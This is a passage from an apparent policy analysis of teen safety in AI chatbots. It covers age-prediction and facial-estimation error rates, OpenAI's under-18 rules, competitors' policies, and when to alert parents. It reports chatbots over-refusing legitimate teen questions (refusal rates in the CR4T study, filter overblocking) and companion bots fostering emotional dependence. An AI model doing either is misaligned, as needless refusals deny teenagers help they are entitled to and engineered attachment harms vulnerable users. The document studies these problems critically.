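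A miss rate alone isn't enough to judge an age-detection system, because a system that put everybody in teen mode would miss no minors. We would also need the share of adults that ChatGPT's system puts in teen mode, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from a fair number of adult subscribers, which show that the mistake happens but not how often.

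The other missing numbers are error rates by exact age, country and language, the time the system needs to recognise a new user, and the share of accounts placed in teen mode only because OpenAI was unsure of the user's age. Exact age matters because mistaking a 13-year-old for an adult is worse than making the same mistake with someone a month short of 18.

OpenAI may also find it hard to measure how often it mistakes minors for adults. A 15-year-old in the adult version has little reason to report the error, while adults placed in teen mode complain and verify their age. If OpenAI learned mainly from these corrections, the model could drift towards missing more minors. A company can avoid this by recruiting families who agree to confirm their ages and testing the model on their accounts. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*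 (2025) also called for outside auditors to test the system, which seems a modest request for software that sorts hundreds of millions of people by age.

### Facial estimates near 18

Persona's selfie check replaces one age estimate with another, so it can still mistake minors for adults, or adults for minors, when they are near 18. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the best public evidence on such checks. It tested six commercial prototypes on about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the photos.

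Errors of that size make it useless to accept everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more. NIST tested a policy called Challenge 25, which accepts people whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof of age, and a stricter version with the threshold at 28. The table shows how often each prototype let a 17-year-old through and how many adults aged 18 to 71 it sent for a further check.

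| Prototype | 17-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 28 | Adults sent on at 25 | Adults sent on at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| ROC | 10.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Yoti | 11.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Dermalog | 13.4% | 4.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| Unissey | 19.1% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Neurotechnology | 35.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 20.9% |

The choice of vendor matters more than whether the age threshold is 25 or 28. Fourteen-year-olds got through much less often, between 0.8% and 20% of the time at a threshold of 25. The adult columns give every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, which understates the burden on a service with many young users. At a threshold of 25, even a perfect estimator would send every 18- to 24-year-old to a further check.

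NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 photos that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself, one a day, in much the same pose. All six overestimated Kalina's age, and their estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day to the next. A 17-year-old who fails a selfie check on Monday may therefore pass on Tuesday, so a company that allows unlimited attempts will let through more minors than a one-photo test suggests.

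Newer algorithms are probably better. The lowest error in the Challenge 25 test was 1.7% in NIST's May 2025 update, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That figure is difficult to compare with the result above for 17-year-olds, the hardest minors to identify, without knowing the exact ages it covers.

The Australian results are worse, mainly because the systems were tested without a buffer. The trial measured how well they could judge whether people, mostly school students, were at least 16. Systems from six providers accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and a quarter of the children under 13. They also turned away 14% of 16-year-olds. These figures exclude two providers that did consistently badly.

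The trial's advice on buffers is less reliable than its data. It recommended that companies with a 16+ gate accept only people whose estimated age is at least 19, because people who really were 19 or older nearly always got through. That pass rate doesn't show how many 15-year-olds the software would estimate to be 19 or older. The trial also suggests that an 18+ gate would accept almost no minors if it required an estimated age of 21 or 22. That is hard to believe, because in NIST's 2024 results every prototype still accepted some 17-year-olds when the threshold was 25. Persona, which took part in the trial, had an average error that ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across different groups of people.

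#### Sex and skin tone

At a threshold of 25, Yoti's 2024 prototype wrongly accepted 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 1.2% of boys. Four of the six prototypes wrongly accepted girls markedly more often than boys, one wrongly accepted boys more often, and one was nearly even.

Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They did not measure skin tone because they considered it technically unreliable to read from photos and thought that algorithms would also respond to other features, such as jaw shape. Among 17-year-old men, Neurotechnology's prototype accepted 84% of those born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Incode's algorithm accepted 5% and 0.3%. The gap is small in absolute terms for Incode's, the better algorithm, but the ratio between the groups is if anything larger.

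Australia's trial grouped people by skin tone and found an average error of 2.55 years for the two lightest of six skin types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The trial judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators devised to detect discrimination and which tolerates differences of up to 20%. The rule is a poor fit for an average error, which doesn't show whether the software guesses too old or too young. A 16-year-old judged too old loses protection, while a 19-year-old judged too young has to show a passport. The figure for the darkest group also comes from only about 2,200 tests, compared with roughly 10,000 for each of the other groups.

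The Guardian later analysed data from the age assurance trial and found lower accuracy for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. FIPR (2026), a British think tank on internet policy, argues that age detection also tends to work poorly for disabled and LGBTQ users, because companies train it mostly on data from people outside these groups.

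### Guessing age from words and voices

Research on chat text is closer to what a chatbot company does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built 8,328 Chinese conversations with language models and tested whether software could tell minors from adults when nobody stated an age. They deliberately included adults who are hard to tell from minors, such as university students and people studying for professional exams.

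In a test on 1,665 conversations, half of them by minors, a carefully prompted Gemini model identified 88% of the minors, and 83% of the users it labelled as minors were minors. Zhang and colleagues' own system reached 90% and 94%. Their system had to quote the words that supported its judgment and check that they were about the user, because "my exam is on Friday" suggests a student, while "my daughter's exam is on Friday" suggests a parent.

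The 94% figure depends on the even split between minors and adults. The published figures imply that the system misclassified about 6% of adults as minors. If minors wrote only 10% of the conversations, about 62% of the speakers it classified as minors would actually be minors. The conversations were also synthetic, and a language model may write a 15-year-old's messages more tidily than a real 15-year-old would.

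People find the task hard too. Fifty adult volunteers read 40 of the conversations, a selection weighted towards difficult ones, and got 73% right. They got 55% right on the borderline cases, barely better than guessing.

When a conversation held too little evidence to judge age, Zhang and colleagues' system returned "not a minor", whereas OpenAI defaults to the teen version. Unlike OpenAI, they also trained a separate step to decide whether a request justified estimating the user's age at all, because school vocabulary alone is not enough reason to do so.

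Younger children often talk to chatbots instead of typing. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models that accept audio on recordings of under-13s. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that answered judged some 5- to 11-year-olds to be over 18. During the research, one provider replaced its model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age, so a company relying on the original for age checks would suddenly have lost them. Stewart and colleagues conclude that testers should examine the whole chain of software a child uses, and that a good score for one model is not enough.

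### An example with 100 million accounts

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and minors own 10% of them. Its age prediction identifies 80% of the minors and wrongly places 5% of the adults in teen mode. These numbers are invented, but neither error rate is unusually high compared with those in the research above.

The system places 8 million minors in teen mode and misses 2 million. It also places 5% of the 90 million adults there, or 4.5 million people. Adults therefore hold 36% of the 12.5 million accounts in teen mode. This share is high because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If minors owned 20% of all accounts and the error rates stayed the same, adults would hold 20% of the accounts in teen mode.

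The company can also move the threshold for treating someone as a minor. The other rows below assume that the scores of minors and adults follow bell curves of the same width.

| Adults wrongly placed | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults in teen mode | Share of teen mode who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 4.4 million | 0.9 million | 14% |
| 5% | 80% | 2.0 million | 4.5 million | 36% |
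| 10% | 89% | 1.1 million | 9.0 million | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 0.5 million | 18.0 million | 65% |

Each further step misplaces more adults for each additional minor it protects. Going from 1% to 5% protects 2.4 million more minors and misplaces 3.6 million more adults, or 1.5 adults for each minor. Going from 5% to 20% protects another 1.5 million minors and misplaces another 13.5 million adults, or nine for each minor. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model or better evidence, such as a reliable signal from the device, because moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

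If a third of the 4.5 million adults misclassified as minors verify their age to correct the mistake, 1.5 million people will have shown an outside company their face or a document. If a million minors also try to verify with a selfie and 5% pass, 50,000 of them will have confirmed adult accounts. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after verification, so their later behaviour would not change that classification. It would be safer to treat a selfie that puts someone near 18 as weaker evidence than a passport, and to keep predicting that user's age.

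### A legal line and a gradual change

Whether someone is legally under 18 depends only on their date of birth, not their maturity. Maturity develops over years and at different rates, and plenty of 17-year-olds handle a graphic novel or a difficult conversation better than some 25-year-olds do. A company that predicts age from behaviour is therefore using signs of this gradual, uneven development to guess whether someone has passed a fixed legal threshold.

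In practice the system measures how closely an account resembles those of known teenagers. It will tend to put adults who live somewhat like teenagers in teen mode, such as a 30-year-old finishing school at night. It will also tend to miss minors who live like adults, such as a 16-year-old who has left home and asks about rent, shift work and benefits, and who may need protection more than most.

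An age cutoff is crude, but it applies to everyone in the same way and doesn't involve assessing anyone's character. A system that detects immaturity might protect immature people better, but the signals OpenAI lists include the age of an account and the hours it is active, which reveal very little about a person's judgement. Adults also have a right to make unwise choices, and a company that restricted them for seeming childish would be taking that right away on very thin evidence.

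Predicting a user's age also involves profiling them. To learn that Sam is 15, the system may use what Sam talks about and when Sam is awake, and the same information hints at Sam's health, sleep and family. The system has to analyse adults too, since it can't exempt them before it knows they are adults. Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring a sensitive attribute from indirect language invites misuse. They say the result should never trigger a high-stakes action on its own, and that doubtful cases need human review and a way to appeal. Meta uses facial estimation more narrowly on Instagram. The Australian trial describes it as a check that typically starts when someone tries to change their date of birth, so most people never encounter it.

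### Defaulting to the teen version when unsure

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when the principles conflict, and commits the company to using the under-18 version when a user's age is in doubt. The reasoning is that a minor in the adult version could be seriously harmed, while an adult in the teen version loses a few features and can get them back with a selfie.

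The rule for acting on a flag, p > C / (B + C), applies here too. B is now the benefit of teen mode to a minor, C is its cost to an adult, and p is the chance that the user is a minor. In the example, the step that wrongly put nine adults in teen mode for each extra minor is worthwhile only if B is more than nine times C. That is plausible if teen mode mainly blocks sexual roleplay and the adult barely notices, but much less plausible if the adult is a novelist and the chatbot now softens their murder scenes. The extra minors are also likely to include many 17-year-olds, who benefit least from teen mode.

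Proving one's age to leave teen mode is a bigger burden than the default implies. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar said they would cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie. Persona deletes the photo within a week, but people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and verification attaches a date of birth or an age estimate to the account that holds those confidences. The people with the most to hide, often for good reasons, will be the least willing to verify their age.

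Age checks also burden some adults more than others. Young adults fail face checks most often because they look closest to 18, and they then need a document to prove their age. According to the Australian trial, younger people, recent migrants and Indigenous Australians are less likely to have one. FIPR adds that if age checks become routine across the internet, hostile sites can use fake checks to steal face images and card details. Smaller chatbot companies may also handle the data less carefully than OpenAI does. In a February 2025 statement quoted by the NYU center, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible".

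The default is still reasonable for mild and reversible limits on content, provided that adults can lift them without always having to scan their face. Two of the products in the Australian trial estimated age on the user's device, so the image never left it. An adult age bracket from the operating system would reveal even less, and OpenAI could accept it unless other evidence strongly contradicted it. A company should also tell users when they are in teen mode only because it was unsure of their age, since that is more accurate than implying it thinks they are children, and easier to accept.

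## What the chatbot should say, refuse or switch off

Once Sam's account is in the teen version of ChatGPT, separate rules shape every reply, whether or not a classifier has flagged anything. Changing the reply is the mildest step a company can take, and it happens far more often than a review, a ban or an alert to a parent. Still, a chatbot that refuses too readily may withhold an answer a teenager needs, and a teenager can find it hard to stop talking to one that is too warm.

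### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

In December 2025, OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teen safety first, encourage offline relationships and support, treat teens like teens, and set clear expectations. Treating teens like teens means neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. When the commitments conflict, safety takes priority. According to Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*, ChatGPT should guide a teen to a safer option even when this conflicts with "maximum intellectual freedom".

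Under the principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with six subjects: suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit or gory material, drugs and dangerous stunts, eating disorders and body image, and requests to hide something unsafe from others. This usually means answering more cautiously and suggesting offline help. However, ChatGPT should decline romantic roleplay even when the teenager presents it as fiction, history or schoolwork, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*.

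The August 2026 revision was more about the chatbot's manner. OpenAI now says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, said it also shouldn't call itself a friend, in remarks quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

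ChatGPT for Teens builds these rules into a product. That headline overstates them, because OpenAI restricts explicit sexual content and romantic or sexual chats, but its announcement doesn't rule out questions about contraception. Most of the additions concern studying. Study Mode asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer, and the chatbot can steer a teenager who seems to be dodging an assignment towards Study Mode. Jonas said randomised trials of Study Mode had shown gains but declined to give figures. Teenagers also get more frequent break reminders, and OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says they see no advertising. O'Leary (2026) says in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that teenagers can't turn the protections off.

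These rules set out how the product is meant to behave, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still missed about a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made.

### Where other companies draw the line

Character.AI, whose users talk to more than ten million invented characters, took a much blunter approach. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, mentions reports of teenagers using it for up to seven hours a day. After several lawsuits, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first capped their chats at two hours a day and then lowered the cap. Teenagers could still use Stories, in which they choose how the characters and plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

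The company gave teenagers notice and lists of other forums and mental health resources. But Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their characters, and asked California to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. There is little public evidence on whether any did or where the teenagers went.

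Adults may soon lose access to their characters too. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and sought a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform will close if no bid allows it to continue.

Under pressure, Meta in 2025 removed passages from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the company also promised to train its models to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm with minors, and to keep minors away from user-made bots designed for sexual roleplay. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but let them keep using its general assistant. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its teen safeguards, including those for chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds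 New Safeguards*. Wilkins (2026) reported the same month in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta had agreed to sweeping changes.

Google lets teenagers use Gemini with stricter content filters than adults get. In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated Gemini's teen and under-13 versions high risk, partly because both looked like the adult product with some safety features added. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults and flags chats in which someone claims to be under 18. Particle News reports that Anthropic was also developing tools to detect minors from cues in their conversations.

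A rule that removes a feature is easier to check than a rule about tone. Anyone with a teen account can see whether Character.AI still offers open-ended chat, whereas checking that ChatGPT never encourages dependence would take thousands of conversations and some agreement about what dependence looks like. This is an advantage of Character.AI's approach, but the approach depends on teenagers giving their true age, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that users could easily enter a false one.

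### Rewriting a reply instead of refusing

An and colleagues propose a way to avoid dead-end refusals without giving dangerous answers. Their method, CR4T (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers), works as a layer between the chatbot and the user. A small classifier first assigns the teenager's message to one of five domains: sex and boundaries, toxicity and social harm, self-harm and emotional distress, risky or illegal behaviour, or substance use. The chatbot writes its reply as usual, and detectors check whether the reply is unsafe or a refusal. If it is either, a model rewrites it. Otherwise the teenager receives it unchanged.

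Each domain has its own rules for what the rewrite should remove and add. In a reply about self-harm, it removes methods and dosages, acknowledges the distress and encourages the teenager to seek support. In a reply about drugs, it removes advice on getting, using or hiding them and adds health information without judging the teenager.

An and colleagues tested CR4T with 513 prompts. Nearly all came from two collections of risky questions that children and teenagers might ask, and 20 were ordinary questions. They put every prompt to four fairly small open models, which produced 2,052 replies. Of these, 262 were unsafe, refusals or, apparently in two cases, both. They compared rewriting only those 262 replies with rewriting all of them.

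| Method | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 (1.2%) | 239 (11.6%) |
| Rewrite every reply | 15 (0.7%) | 187 (9.1%) |
| Rewrite only unsafe replies and refusals | 8 (0.4%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Selective rewriting fixed 177 of the 262 problem replies, or 68%. It fixed 95 of 99 for Qwen 2.5 but only 31 of 91 for Llama 3.1. Rewriting every reply raised Llama's refusal rate from 17% to 25%, probably because a cautious model also refuses to rewrite sensitive text.

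Two other language models scored the 262 replies from 1 to 5 before and after the treatment. The average score rose from 3.65 to 4.09 for constructive guidance and from 3.54 to 3.93 for useful information. Guidance scores rose most for self-harm, from 3.50 to 4.16. The two models' scores agreed only weakly to moderately, and no teenager took part in the study.

Refusals outnumbered unsafe replies by more than nine to one, and An and colleagues suggest that shutting down a conversation may be the bigger failing. The numbers don't quite support this, because the experiment counted every refusal as a failure, including correct ones, and one of its two collections, MinorBench, tests whether models refuse questions unsuitable for children. Unsafe replies were probably undercounted too, since they were identified by LlamaGuard, a later version of which caught only 8% of risky snippets in the YouthSafe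 test.

CR4T's rewrite separates the decision to withhold information from the decision to end the conversation. A chatbot can be right to withhold a dosage but wrong to stop talking to the user, so the argument for CR4T can hold even if most refusals are justified.

The method's weak point is probably the first step, in which the classifier chooses a domain. It chose the right one about 85% of the time, so roughly one message in seven would get the wrong rules. It also can choose only one domain, but a teenager who asks how many painkillers are too many might be curious, taking drugs or suicidal. If the classifier chose substance use, the rewrite would offer health information to a suicidal teenager who needed someone to ask them about suicide.

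### How much do teen safeguards overblock?

The best measurements of overblocking come from web filters, an older technology. In a 2002 *JAMA* study, Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested the filters that American schools and libraries used. When set to block only pornography, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. The strictest setting blocked 91% of pornographic sites, only four percentage points more, but it also blocked 24% of health sites.

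The errors were also uneven. Even at the mildest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A modern language model handles context far better than those filters did, so its error rates are probably lower. But it is still likely to wrongly block these kinds of question most often, because they share vocabulary with the material a company wants to block.

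The evidence on chatbots is thin. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied a set of ready-made teen policies, warns that vague definitions can lead to "overly broad filtering". OpenAI has also started publishing results for under-18s on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but its announcement doesn't mention a measure of needless refusals. A company that publishes results only on unsafe replies has a reason to refuse more, since outsiders can't see how many of the refusals are needless.

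OpenAI's October rule on weapons and security systems overblocks deliberately. A 16-year-old who picks locks as a hobby will lose some help from the chatbot. OpenAI presumably thinks this loss is small compared with the benefit of preventing one attack, and it may be right, but it should say that it has chosen to accept false positives.

### The case for letting teenagers explore

The argument for a permissive chatbot is that adolescents form their values by trying out ideas, that a private place to ask questions helps them do it, and that blanket refusal takes that place away and may push them somewhere worse.

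The first premise is fairly safe, since it fits Erikson's and Marcia's accounts of identity. But it supports exploration in general, and a chatbot may be a poor place for it. Friends get bored, argue back and remember when a teenager said the opposite last week. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a teenager is trying out makes every idea feel like a success without testing it.

The second premise has some direct support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 posts about chatbot relationships, probably written by teenagers, selected from 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities about AI. The writers described finding comfort and recognition in their companions, and using them to explore identity and rehearse difficult relationships. Constant availability and freedom from judgement seem to matter most to young people who face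 stigma or have few people to talk to.

The study has clear limits. A language model guessed which posters were teenagers, and in a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teen-relevant were labelled correctly. People who post about a chatbot relationship are unlikely to be typical chatbot users. The posts also show what teenagers felt they gained, which may differ from what they actually gained.

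Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people disclose more to machines because they feel less exposed to judgement, but that feeling doesn't make the conversation secure. Sam may feel that ChatGPT is as private as a locked diary, yet classifiers score what Sam types and staff may read it. A company that relies on the value of a private place to ask questions should tell teenagers how private the chatbot is.

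The third premise is the least certain, though most of it is plausible. Teenagers who can't ask one chatbot can ask another, and An and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy restriction makes adolescents want the forbidden thing more. Jonas likewise argued that teenagers will use AI anyway and that the alternative is less safe, though OpenAI benefits if people believe this. Researchers could have tested the premise by following the teenagers who left Character.AI after its ban.

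OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers from AI until 18 with telling an earlier generation to avoid search engines. It reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Those categories could cover almost any question, and the same teenagers may also use it for company late at night. Still, the figure suggests that a complete ban would deprive many teenagers of something useful.

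Together, the premises support answering teenagers' questions, including uncomfortable ones, and letting them argue and write. They give much weaker support to a chatbot that acts as a devoted friend, because teenagers don't need a simulated friendship to work out what they think about God or capitalism.

### The case for keeping chatbots 18+

The same openness also supports the opposing argument, because a teenager who is still working out who they are and who to trust gets attached more easily and is easier to influence. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said of companion chatbots, "They are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency." His organisation concludes that nobody under 18 should use them.

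The Reddit posts support part of this. Users also described emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, disrupted schoolwork, and companions that drifted into romantic or sexual roles they hadn't wanted. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, or grief when a character changed. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for signs of attachment and distress, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are. But they do cast doubt on whether reminding a teenager "I'm an AI" is enough.

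Product design can make attachment more likely. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI had characters email users to draw them into more conversations. These emails are hard to defend as support for exploration, because a companion that helps someone explore should sometimes encourage them to leave. A company that earns more from longer use has little reason to build such a companion.

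Some critics go further and want chatbots kept from minors until companies show that the safeguards work. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) mentions a Senate bill that would ban chatbots for minors. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that child safety experts said OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. Their reasoning resembles the rule for medicines. The company knows most about the product and profits from it, so it should have to prove the product is safe before teenagers use it.

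This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's reply that teenagers need AI for their future doesn't answer it, because something useful can still need testing first. But an age limit is harder to enforce on a chatbot than on a medicine. A pharmacist can withhold a drug, while an 18+ chatbot has to estimate its users' ages, and OpenAI's age prediction at one point missed about 12% of minors. Under an 18+ rule, a 15-year-old who gets through has an adult account with no teen protections, and a teenager who needs help has a reason to hide their age.

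The demand also needs a standard of proof. "Shown to work" could mean that the chatbot gives the right referral 95% of the time, or that teenagers who use it are no worse off than those who don't. The first can be tested within weeks, but testing the second would take years, and the technology would change several times before the results arrived.

The evidence seems to justify an age limit on companion personas but not on question answering. ITIF, which opposes blanket bans, also prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms. But a limit on apps sold as companions would not cover general chatbots that people use in the same way. A rule about behaviour, such as OpenAI's ban on encouraging dependence, addresses the harm in both kinds of product. Its drawback is that a lonely 14-year-old who types "you're my only friend" at midnight and gets a short reminder that ChatGPT is software may feel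 rejected. ChatGPT should instead take the loneliness seriously, stay honest about what it is, and ask who else is around.

### Four difficult requests

If a 15-year-old asks whether emergency contraception still works after two days, the chatbot should answer directly and say where to get the pill. The question is urgent because the most common pill becomes less effective with time, and its makers recommend taking it within three days. The chatbot can also suggest talking to a trusted adult, but giving only that advice would be harmful, since the teenager may spend the third day working up the courage to do it. If the message suggests that someone forced them to have sex, the chatbot should also ask about their safety.

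When a 14-year-old asks how people know they're gay, the chatbot should answer much as a good school counsellor would. The question isn't sexually explicit, though a crude filter may treat it that way. The chatbot should avoid deciding for the teenager whether they are gay. It should also be careful about its standard advice to tell a parent, because some teenagers have good reason not to.

Extremist ideas are harder to handle. A 16-year-old who writes that democracy has failed and a strongman should take over may be repeating a video, provoking the chatbot, or starting to believe it. Refusing to discuss the idea would support the claim, common in extremist circles, that mainstream institutions are afraid of the argument, but agreeing would be worse. The chatbot should explain the idea accurately, give the strongest objections and ask what draws the teenager to it. It should decline to play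 a recruiter, because a persuasive character in a long roleplay pushes the teenager in one direction without anyone arguing back. It should also refuse to help find targets, since that request goes beyond exploring an idea.

Helping Sam improve a paragraph of the revenge story is ordinary editing. Playing the killer in the first person while Sam plays along is closer to rehearsal, and OpenAI's policies for developers list violent roleplay as a separate category. The most informative detail is whether the classmates in the story are real. If they are, the chatbot could suggest inventing some instead, which is sound advice for a writer. It could also ask what happened at school, since it would learn more from Sam's answer than from the story.

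### Topic, moment or account

In these examples, the right reply depends only partly on the subject. A company can apply a restriction to a topic, a moment in a conversation or a whole account, and each suits a different kind of risk.

| Restriction attached to | Suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Information that is dangerous whoever asks | No lethal dosages | Blocks harmless users too |
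| Moment | A state that may pass | More caution during a bleak night | Depends on an unreliable classifier |
| Account | Rules that hold regardless of mood | No romantic roleplay with under-18s | Can outlast the reason for it |

Topic restrictions work best when they are narrow. Banning descriptions of self-harm methods removes very little of value and still lets the chatbot help a minor who wants to talk about self-harm, which a ban on the whole topic would prevent. OpenAI's developer policies are mostly narrow in this way. They restrict graphic sexual content and harmful body ideals, which leaves room for sex education and questions about food.

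Temporary restrictions best suit minors whose behaviour is still changing, because they end when the moment that prompted them has passed. If Sam types that life isn't worth living, ChatGPT can be more careful about medicines for the rest of that conversation and perhaps for a few days. The classifier that triggers this will often be wrong, but an unnecessarily careful answer, like an unneeded helpline number, does a teenager little harm. The change may confuse a teenager who got an answer on Tuesday and a refusal on Thursday, so ChatGPT should explain it briefly, for example by saying, "I'm being careful about this because of what you told me earlier."

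Account-wide restrictions make sense for the chatbot's persona, because the danger comes from months of repetition and no single message reveals it. They are a poor response to a teenager's conduct. If a company switched off creative writing for Sam because of one revenge story, it would be treating a week's writing as a lasting trait. Any account restriction imposed over something a teenager wrote should have an end date.

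### Should the limits loosen between 13 and 17?

OpenAI treats 13 to 17 as a single age band, and the Institute's tests confirmed this. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, encourages developers to give younger users more protection. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT is rolling out age-appropriate features for teens* calls for controls that loosen as teenagers get older and show they are responsible.

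There is a strong argument for loosening restrictions as teenagers get older. Under the principle of evolving capacities, a 17-year-old should have more say than a 13-year-old, and a single age band gives the older one too little freedom or the younger one too little protection. It also makes the change at 18 abrupt. The day before they turn 18, a teenager has a chatbot that won't write a graphic war scene, and the next day they can use the full adult version with no practice in handling it.

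Loosening a chatbot's limits as teenagers get older is better than loosening them for good behaviour. To decide whether a teenager was responsible, a company would have to keep judging their character from their chats, and the teenagers who most needed to talk about something alarming would learn to keep quiet. Loosening by age avoids that judgement but needs a reliable date of birth. Age prediction struggles to tell 17 from 18 and would do no better with 15 and 16, so a company should loosen the limits only where a parent, a document or the device supplies the date. Everyone else would stay in the younger band, which is unfair to 17-year-olds whose parents won't help.

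Chatbots could give teenagers frank information about sex, drugs and politics by 16, along with darker fiction, because withholding that information does more harm as they come to need it. They should refuse to give instructions for self-harm at any age. The ban on romantic personas should probably be the last limit lifted, at 18, since older teenagers are more likely than younger ones to want a romantic partner, and no evidence so far suggests that they find it easier to leave a simulated one.

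## When to tell parents or the police

When ChatGPT gives a more careful reply or switches off a feature, only the teenager needs to know. But once a company tells a parent or the police, it can't take the information back, and other people decide what happens next. American schools have faced a similar problem with monitoring software, and doctors have long had to decide when to break a teenager's confidence.

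### What OpenAI tells parents

OpenAI alerts only a parent or guardian who has linked accounts with the teenager. Either the adult or the teen can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teen can link to only one adult at a time. The table is based on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026.

| Concern | What triggers a notice | Who reviews it first |
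|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A serious concern | Specially trained reviewers |
| Disordered eating | Behaviour that could signal a health problem | Specially trained reviewers |
| Violence, permanent ban | OpenAI closes the account over conversations about acts of violence | Process may differ |
| Violence, milder measures | ChatGPT ends a chat or suspends the account over a serious concern about harm to others | Process may differ |

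OpenAI is still rolling out the notices in the last row. It may well have people review them, but it promises human review only for self-harm and disordered eating. If an automated decision to end a chat can trigger a notice without that review, a parent could be told that their child may be dangerous before anyone has read the conversation. When danger is rare, most flags that no person has checked are false, so it would be a mistake to leave out human review here.

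A notice briefly describes the type of concern, mentions any ban or suspension, and points to sources of support. It never includes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply it. In the example Moon describes, the parent gets an alert about an "important update" and can click through to learn that OpenAI deactivated the account under its rules on acts of violence. Withholding the conversation protects the teenager's privacy, but the parent can't tell whether their child made a threat or wrote a film script that a reviewer misread.

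OpenAI tries to prevent that mistake earlier. It extended its alerts to violence bans in a 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its parental controls announcement. The update says the new notices are not meant to cover fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. These exclusions are sensible because they cover much of what an ordinary teenager might type about violence. But the exclusion for fiction only works if OpenAI recognises fiction, and stories are among the things classifiers most often get wrong.

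The 2025 announcement admits that some alerts will be false but argues that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That is a fair choice for a suicidal teenager with a kind parent, but it is harder to defend for every concern and every family.

A teenager can also appeal a ban or suspension. Winning the appeal restores the account but doesn't undo what the parent has heard, so OpenAI should send the parent a correction whenever it reverses a decision that led to a notice.

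#### Who the alerts miss

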